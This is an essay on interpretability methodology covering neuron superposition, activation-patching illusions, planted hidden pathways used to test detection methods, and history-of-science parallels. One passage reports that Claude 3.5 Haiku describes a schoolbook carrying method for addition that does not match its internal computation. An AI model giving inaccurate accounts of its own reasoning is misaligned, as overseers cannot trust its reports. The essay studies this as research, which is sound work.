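Researchers can also disagree because they divide the network into different units. In the early 2020s many of them stopped trying to explain individual neurons, because these seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers first have to separate the concepts, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

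Nick Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. An automated project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

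The models and tools have changed since then, and so has the standard for what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop would see a single job that had grown, even though sorting its inputs by spelling would suggest unrelated jobs. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one, and on how many weak activations to include.

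The November study from Anthropic's programme reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added "John", which is also part of the program's name, John the Ripper. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions, and an automated description of when it was active did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

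This is useful support for Cammarata because it comes from another organisation and uses a different kind of measurement. However, 1% is a proportion of occasions and 90% is a proportion of neuron poles, so the figures don't confirm each other. Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds with the J-lens, which translates internal activations into words by averaging the output's sensitivity over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts this average. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, so their case doesn't depend only on the lens.

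Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire supplied more evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is better evidence for his view than the essay alone but not an independent check on it.

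*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the removal test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is far too many to read through to follow a computation. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which suggests that larger models are easier to understand, but the share is a better guide to whether most neurons are idle at any moment.

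The group also found that expert neurons look more selective than they are when researchers measure them only on the tokens that reach their expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method, rather than the model, grouped the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are grouped. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

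Other comparisons between units also depend on the measure and the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Sparsity here refers to how few units are needed, not how easily people can understand them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This need not contradict Cammarata, who says that the last layer of another early image classifier was also hard to read and attributes this to that network's architecture.

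Neurons have one clear advantage over learned features. They are part of the network itself, so they can't be artifacts of an auxiliary network, and they don't change when someone retrains an autoencoder from another seed. But this doesn't show that each neuron is a natural unit of explanation. Success at controlling the model can't settle the question either. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which we should expect if many different directions can push the output the same way.

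## Interventions that produce the right answer by the wrong route

In a neural network, the closest counterpart to the mesosome is an intervention that changes the output as predicted, but through parts that do nothing on ordinary inputs. The effect is real, but it is not evidence that the network normally uses the patched part.

An intervention is most likely to produce the right answer by the wrong route when researchers let an optimiser choose what to patch. A whole MLP may carry several kinds of information, so researchers often patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with a random direction and adjusts it until patching along it gives the answer the researcher wants. With more flexible mappings, researchers can fit almost any algorithm to a network, but the problem can arise even with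 a single direction.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can happen. Let v be a direction of length 1, a the activation in the run that receives the patch, and a* the activation in the run that supplies it. Patching along v gives

a + (v · a* − v · a) v

The bracket measures how much further a* extends along v than a does, and the patch moves a by that amount.

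Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

Suppose the network runs on 1 and the experimenter patches in activations from a run on 5.

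| What the experimenter patches | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them gives the right output. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used information about the input from h₁ to change h₂, which affects the output but which no input ever moves. h₃, the only unit that normally carries the signal, stayed at 1.

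This can happen in real MLPs. In GPT-2, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Some of that activity will usually vary with whatever the researcher is studying.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the task Kevin Wang and colleagues studied, in which GPT-2 completes a sentence about John and Mary with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 has to keep track of the order of the names, and Wang and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order among that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They tested both on new names and sentence templates, and measured how much patching along each direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A reduction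 above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

No direction in the residual stream is strictly disconnected from the output, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their residual-stream direction that three heads known to copy the name do not read. This made little difference. But in the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. They concluded that the MLP direction had activated a dormant pathway, and called the result an interpretability illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the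 MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

The same argument may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many layers of a larger GPT-2, editing a fact in an MLP's weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. If most MLPs contain such a direction, an edit can succeed in most of them, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

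### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the test for an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusions.

They show this with the copying network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shortened direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect, even though Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the genuine carrier of the signal. The diagonal direction loses only 60%, so the test would wrongly rank it above h₃.

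The result changes if the experimenter first rescales the shortened direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5 and no loss, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the loss larger. The test therefore doesn't reject h₃. It doesn't reject the diagonal either, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and both shortened directions point that way. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish more there, but the copying network gives little reason to trust it.

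Wu and colleagues also make a more general objection that doesn't depend on this calculation: even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing keeps a network's activity out of directions that the next layer ignores. They call this a simple fact about the geometry of representations. There may also be several legitimate ways to describe one computation. In the copying network, patching from 1 to 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. One could therefore say that the network computes x − x + x, where the first two copies of the input cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if you rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the signal carrier and the other two directions become a disconnected and dormant pair.

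Wu and colleagues thought the experimental evidence was weak as well. Patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that it gets right more than 90% of the time. They got about the same figure themselves and regarded it as a failure to find anything. They also pointed out that if a model's probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its log-odds would fall by about 50% with no change in behaviour. GPT-2, however, started with odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing its log-odds by 46.7% leaves odds of between six and seven to one, which is a substantial change but seldom enough to overturn the answer.

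Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment, on facts, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return, and it would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues added that they would regard any real cases, if established, as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

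Makelov and colleagues considered the possibility that the MLP really contains two signals that cancel, and that patching along one direction separates them. They admitted that they had no definition of the true explanation, but they thought cancellation unlikely because it would mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts contains such a pair, including MLPs with random weights.

The two groups largely agree about the measurements and mostly dispute what they are evidence for. The result is real evidence that a direction can influence the answer, but the −8% and the result with random weights count heavily against the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to keep track of names. Wu and colleagues are right that having a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction, but their reply doesn't show that the network uses this direction.

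### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, addressed part of this dispute by comparing the effect of DAS with that of copying a whole activation, at 18,221 places in six unmodified models of up to a billion parameters. Copying involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

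The training objective caused most of the excess. DAS is usually trained to maximise the intervention's effect, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that the researcher has found what the network uses.

But this comparison can't identify every wrong route, and an excess doesn't always indicate one. In the copying network, the diagonal direction and the whole activation both give 5, so there is no excess. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine gives 140.7%, which exceeds the whole activation's 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their method measures how much of an effect the network produces but doesn't determine whether the rest is an illusion or latent structure.

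Copying a whole part is also an imperfect reference. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the usual estimate from activation patching also includes interactions, where one part's effect depends on the state of the others. They recommend using these interactions as a diagnostic, because each way of removing them can fail.

### Harmless and harmful departures

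Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem: interventions create activations the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all normal activations for some class lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. The paper reports such departures from normal activations with DAS, with sparse autoencoders and with patches that add the average difference between two classes.

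Departures from ordinary activations can be harmless, because later layers may not use the unusual part of an activation, or may respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. They do harm when they activate a hidden pathway, which is any part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the output under intervention.

Grant and colleagues give a small example. A network has three units that are active only when their input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if their activations add up to more than zero. There are two ordinary activations for each class:

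- A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third unit computes the first two numbers minus the last two, which is 0 or less on all four inputs, so the unit stays inactive. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit then computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units are inactive, so the network assigns the input to class A entirely because of a unit that no ordinary input activates. Adding the same difference to the second B activation also produces class A, but through a unit that A inputs do use. The intervention succeeds both times, so its success rate cannot show that one of the routes is abnormal.

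An intervention may also appear safe in one context and cause a different error in another. In an extension of the example, the patched network answers A in one context but switches to a third class, C, in another, where it normally would not. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from normal activations and trying it in several contexts.

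Grant and colleagues also found that penalising departures from normal activations during DAS training could make the resulting activations more normal without reducing accuracy. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a small departure may still activate a hidden pathway. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the model may not care which route the effect takes. They acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

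### Planting hidden pathways

To test such methods, researchers need interventions whose routes they already know. Some have built whole networks with known mechanisms. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, instead added hidden pathways to four existing language models: GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted pathways for subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and for choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". They used a third task, the one with John and Mary, only to test unmodified models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all.

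Each planted unit responded to activity along one direction, with a threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt. The units were inactive on every test prompt and left the models' answers unchanged, but an intervention could push the activity past the threshold. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off and repeat the intervention. If an intervention that had produced the intended answer now failed, it had worked by the wrong route, through the planted units.

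Some pathways used new units, and others drove existing neurons outside their normal range. The most difficult kind spread its influence over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen scored several detection methods by the probability that each would rate a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The simplest methods measured how far the patched activation lay from its nearest normal neighbours. A more elaborate method repeated the intervention while holding each later neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. A variant first moved the whole pattern of later activity towards similar normal patterns. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks.

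| Method | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal neighbours | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring normal patterns, then holding in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations did not identify the wrong routes. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 in every model, which means wrong-route successes were usually closer to normal than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Trusting interventions that stay close to normal activations would then favour those that work by the wrong route.

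The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because holding a normally silent unit at zero is almost the same as switching the planted pathway off. Liu and Chen treat those cases as a sanity check. Pathways that stay within range are the real test, and results on them varied widely. Restoring normal patterns helped with both Pythia models, but no method worked reliably on Qwen's pronoun task.

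DAS also tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in single neurons, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. On the agreement task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the natural signal, the penalty left fewer successes, and nearly all of them still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

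### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore took the unmodified models and applied the test that holds later neurons in range. They counted a success as suspicious if abnormal neuron activity contributed more than the model's typical margin between the two answers. For ordinary patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious, and none in Qwen.

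They then prevented DAS from using the main direction of variation and the direction it had originally learned. In Pythia-6.9B it still succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of these successes was suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious. These may have come by the wrong route, but that is unconfirmed because nobody planted the pathways and later layers may have reacted to the restriction on the neurons.

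The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about pathways that are visible in single neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those that stayed within range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt. At the 4,300 places where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect of DAS but none from copying the whole activation, about three quarters of the total effect ran through changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz also used a much lower threshold, so their results are compatible with Liu and Chen's.

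### Which of the four tests a wrong route passes

A wrong-route result can easily look clear, because the effect may be large and consistent. In the copying network it is perfect. A control with random weights would have raised doubts about the direction in GPT-2's MLP, since the same kind of direction appeared in an MLP that had learned nothing. But this control is less useful if training created the hidden pathway, because the random network would then lack it.

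Replicating a result does little to rule out this kind of error. The MLP direction worked on new names and templates, and Liu and Chen kept finding the planted pathways with DAS when they changed the random seed. A second team using DAS on the same model would probably get the same result and draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

Agreement between methods can mislead. In the copying network, a probe along the diagonal reads the input perfectly, because h₁ varies with the input. Steering along the diagonal changes the output, because h₂ affects the output, and patching there also works. All three methods would therefore point to a direction that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Methods that alter something else, such as copying the whole activation or restricting the neurons in later layers, are more useful here.

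A wrong route may also fit a plausible mechanism, so a proposed mechanism is evidence against a wrong route only if it is as detailed as the one Makelov and colleagues gave for the direction in GPT-2's residual stream. They identified the heads that write information about the order of the names to that direction, and showed that it closely matches the direction to which the heads receiving the information are most sensitive. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but its position alone is weaker evidence that it passes the information on.

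## Fit with a plausible mechanism

Makelov and colleagues trusted one direction in GPT-2's residual stream partly because they could name the attention heads that write to it and read from it. This illustrates Bechtel's last factor, that researchers believe a result more readily when they can see how the system could have produced it. But a mechanism may seem plausible only because it is familiar, rather than because strong evidence supports it.

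### Three uses of plausibility

Bayes's theorem helps to separate what plausibility can contribute. If the odds of a claim are its probability of being true divided by its probability of being false, then

odds after a result = odds before × P(result if the mechanism is right) / P(result if it is wrong)

A claim's plausibility can set its odds before the result is known, and so determine how much evidence to ask for. If a method detects 80% of true claims and has a 20% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier calculation, each independent positive result multiplies the odds by four. A claim that starts with a probability of 0.5 passes 0.9 after two positive results, while one that starts at 0.05 passes it after four.

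A plausible mechanism can also make sense of an existing result. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that responded to small moving spots, and called them bug detectors. Bechtel thinks the result looked less like an artefact because frogs need to notice bugs to eat them. This counts as evidence, but only weakly if the explanation came after the result, because people can think of a use for almost anything a cell responds to. If the cells had preferred large dark shapes, for example, someone could have said that they help frogs notice herons.

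A mechanism is most useful when it predicts something nobody has yet observed. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) gives the example of an orchid that Darwin examined in 1862, whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that some insect had to pollinate it, and predicted that Madagascar was home to a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. There would have been little reason to expect such a moth without Darwin's account of pollination, so the discovery made the second factor in the formula large.

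Researchers can easily count a mechanism's plausibility twice. If they require less evidence for a result because the mechanism is plausible, they can't also cite the result's fit with that mechanism as further support.

### A cure that worked for the wrong reason

Allchin's *To Err is Science* describes a case in which a well-supported theory misled a careful scientist. Christiaan Eijkman began to study beriberi in 1886, when the germ theory of disease was new and successful. Outbreaks on ships, in prisons and in poor neighbourhoods suggested an infection, so he looked for a microbe. He found that chickens fed polished white rice developed a similar disease, and that the coating removed by polishing cured it. With the head of Java's public health service, he then compared the diets of 280,000 prisoners in 100 prisons. The comparison strongly supported the link with polished rice, and prisons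 that changed their rice had fewer cases.

Eijkman concluded that the rice was the source of a bacterium and that the coating contained an antitoxin. His successor, Gerrit Grijns, suspected that the coating contained a nutrient that people need. The prison survey fitted both accounts, but Grijns's account also predicted that other diets lacking the nutrient would cause beriberi. Grijns found that tapioca root and sago did cause it and a local bean prevented it. The nutrient was thiamine, or vitamin B1.

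Eijkman's data were good and his intervention worked, but the mechanism he proposed was wrong, and data from more prisons would not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a researcher can steer a network successfully and still be wrong about the mechanism.

### Molecules that did not exist

The dispute over oxidative phosphorylation lasted longer and involved a whole field. Cells store energy by attaching phosphate to a molecule called ADP to make ATP. By the 1940s biochemists understood how this happens when a cell breaks down sugar without oxygen. The cell makes a phosphate compound, called a high-energy intermediate, which passes its phosphate to ADP. But cells that use oxygen make most of their ATP by another process, oxidative phosphorylation, and nobody knew how the reactions with oxygen drove it.

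In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that this process also used high-energy intermediates. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay later interviewed 34 researchers in the field for *A possible history of the field*. One recalled telling a colleague about the intermediate in the simpler process. The colleague immediately asked why the other process shouldn't work the same way, and went on to formulate the theory. The guess was sensible because cells often reuse chemistry that works.

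Biochemists then reported finding the missing intermediates at least sixteen times. As Allchin recounts, some reports were speculative, but many rested on sound experiments. Several researchers had an extract that did help to produce ATP, though by a different route from the one they supposed. The most promising claim came in 1963 from Paul Boyer, who later won a Nobel Prize for other work. Using radioactive phosphate as a tracer, he found it attached to a protein as phosphohistidine, and he checked for errors that earlier researchers had made. He later found phosphohistidine in the bacterium *E. coli*, where it took part in a different reaction. Further separation of his original material showed that this other reaction had also produced his first results.

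Fifteen of the sixteen results were reproducible. Two researchers reported an intermediate containing iodine. A second laboratory found their mistake by repeating the experiment, getting the same signal, and tracing it to radioactive iodine that the first laboratory had failed to rinse away.

The chemical theory also affected how researchers treated failure. Each refuted claim counted against one molecule but barely weakened their belief that *some* intermediate existed, so they kept searching. This reasoning is valid up to a point, but confidence that some intermediate exists is little reason to believe in any particular candidate. Similarly, some parts of GPT-2 must carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb, but this is very little evidence for a claim about a specific head.

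The pressure to find an intermediate also lowered standards in at least one laboratory. Its director announced at a conference that a member of his group had identified one, then withdrew the claim when the researcher could not repeat the results under supervision.

### Mitchell's alternative

In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that no intermediate was needed. In his account, the reactions with oxygen push protons across the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, creating a difference in concentration and voltage. An enzyme in the membrane then uses the protons' return flow to make ATP, much as a turbine uses water from behind a dam.

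Most biochemists found this strange. One whom Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed had heard about the theory from a colleague who had visited Mitchell. Mitchell was watching the needle of an acidity meter and said it was moving, but the visitor couldn't see it move, and had a good laugh about it. The biochemists weren't unreasonable to ask for more evidence. In his Nobel lecture, *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences*, Mitchell (1978) describes his postulates as almost entirely hypothetical when he published them.

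Evidence for Mitchell's hypothesis about oxidative phosphorylation soon appeared, but it did not settle the dispute. Scorzato's *The oxidative phosphorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity* describes the main findings and how Mitchell's opponents replied.

| Finding | Explanation under the chemical theory |
|---|---|
| Mitochondria expel protons as they use oxygen | The intermediate powers this as a side effect |
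| Chemicals that stop ATP production also let protons leak through the membrane | They destroy the intermediate |
| The process requires an intact membrane | The enzymes need a membrane for support |
| Chloroplasts, which make ATP in plants, can make it in the dark if researchers set up a proton difference | This is not how they normally make it |

Each finding fitted Mitchell's theory, but his opponents could fit it into theirs with one extra assumption. In the formula, these results were fairly probable under both theories, so the odds changed little. In 1971 Slater published a list of eight problems for each theory. No one had found the intermediates that the chemical theory required. Mitchell's theory seemed to require a membrane voltage of 370 millivolts, which no one had seen in a natural or artificial membrane.

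Efraim Racker and Walter Stoeckenius carried out the decisive experiment in 1974. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, they built artificial membrane bubbles containing only two enzymes, the mitochondrial enzyme that makes ATP and a bacterial enzyme that pumps protons when light falls on it. When they turned on the light, the bubbles made ATP. The chemical theory gave no reason to expect this, because the bubbles contained none of the enzymes that were supposed to produce the intermediate.

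An opponent could still have argued that real mitochondria don't work like the bubbles. This objection resembles the worry about patches that activate a dormant pathway, since both concern what a system can do in a state that an experimenter has created. The objection was weak here because researchers already knew that working mitochondria expel protons. The opponent would have needed both an intermediate that nobody could find and some further mechanism to stop the protons from driving ATP production, so it was simpler to give up the intermediate.

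Allchin adds that biochemists abandoned the intermediates because they learned what the old results were evidence of, often a nearby reaction or another part of the same system, and not only because Mitchell's evidence improved. This standard is also useful for disputes about networks. Makelov and colleagues' criticism of the direction in GPT-2's MLP was persuasive largely because they could explain how patching that direction changed the output even though the MLP does not normally determine it.

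### What makes a mechanism plausible in a network

Biologists could judge a proposed mechanism by chemistry, anatomy and evolution. A reaction has to release enough energy, the parts have to be close enough to interact, and the organism has to benefit from the result, or at least not be harmed much.

Interpretability researchers have some equally firm constraints. In a model such as GPT-2, information about a noun can reach a later verb only through attention, and a part in the fifth layer cannot receive the output of the ninth. Researchers also know what training rewards, starting with accurate prediction of the next token. These facts rule out many mechanisms but usually leave many more possible.

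Researchers often choose among the rest by imagining how a person would program the task. This is a much weaker guide, because training does not select for procedures that are easy to write down. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned to use sines and cosines, which few programmers would have thought of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that some explanations in interpretability seemed plausible at first but turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing inside the model.

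### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

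They then traced the calculation with an attribution graph. To make one, researchers train a form of transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph for this sum had two main parallel paths. One combined the approximate sizes of the numbers to produce an estimate of about 92. The other combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to produce the answer's last digit, 5. Both paths are needed to determine the answer. If the estimate limits the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only possibility that ends in 5.

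A model's description of its own method is poor evidence about the mechanism unless someone has checked it against the internal computation. The schoolbook account of how the model adds is plausible because it gives the right answer, any programmer would consider it, and the model produces it when asked. But the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add by getting answers right, and nothing in that training requires its explanation to match its method.

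Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the two paths by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for a pair of last digits produces a regular grid of points, and a feature for an approximate sum produces a diagonal band. This method gives much better evidence for the two paths than guessing what each feature does from a few examples. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in other contexts that required the same sum, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

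However, an attribution graph describes the stand-in features on one prompt. Where these fail to reproduce the model's activations, the graph includes an unexplained remainder, and some carrying of digits could be hidden there. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nikankin and colleagues provide some independent support in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that arithmetic in open models depended on many neurons that each followed a simple rule, such as being active when the answer lies in a certain range. This doesn't confirm the graph for Haiku, which is a different model, but it makes the absence of a schoolbook procedure less surprising.

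### Labels that fit only the best examples

Lindsey and colleagues could check a feature on every relevant input when they studied small sums, but researchers can rarely do this. More often, they label a feature by looking only at the passages where it is most active. The label then makes the feature seem plausible as part of a circuit. For example, a feature called "legal contracts" seems to belong in an explanation of how a model drafts a lease.

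Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a sample of text. The 20 strongest activations all come from contracts, but only 2,000 of the 10,000 do. A "contracts" label based on those 20 examples would be wrong for 80% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Weighting by strength lowers the share it misses. If the feature averages 5 on contracts and 1 elsewhere, its total activation is 10,000 on contracts and 8,000 elsewhere, so the label misses 44% of the total. Whether that 44% matters depends on what later layers do with weak activations, which reading examples can't show.

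*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports a real case of this problem. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text often suggested a single clear concept, but the same neuron's top sentences from another collection suggested a different concept just as clearly. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt their label for the neuron.

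In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a larger version of GPT-2. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its label and only that text, and whether intervening on the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named. Labelling methods have improved since then, but both tests are still good. High label scores are not enough by themselves, since features from networks with random weights can also get them.

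Names for attention heads carry a similar risk. Researchers usually identify a head by its behaviour on one simple test and then use the name wherever the head appears.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The induction head, which continues a pattern by copying, is probably the best-understood kind of attention head. Suppose a text mentions "Professor Okonkwo", and the word "Professor" appears again a page later. An induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Professor" and makes "Okonkwo" more likely as the next word.

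This takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "Okonkwo" (treated here as one token) now includes the fact that "Professor" came before. The induction head then finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. In very small models, researchers can read this procedure almost directly from the weights.

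Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to improve its later predictions. They measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In many of their 34 models, the difference rose early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

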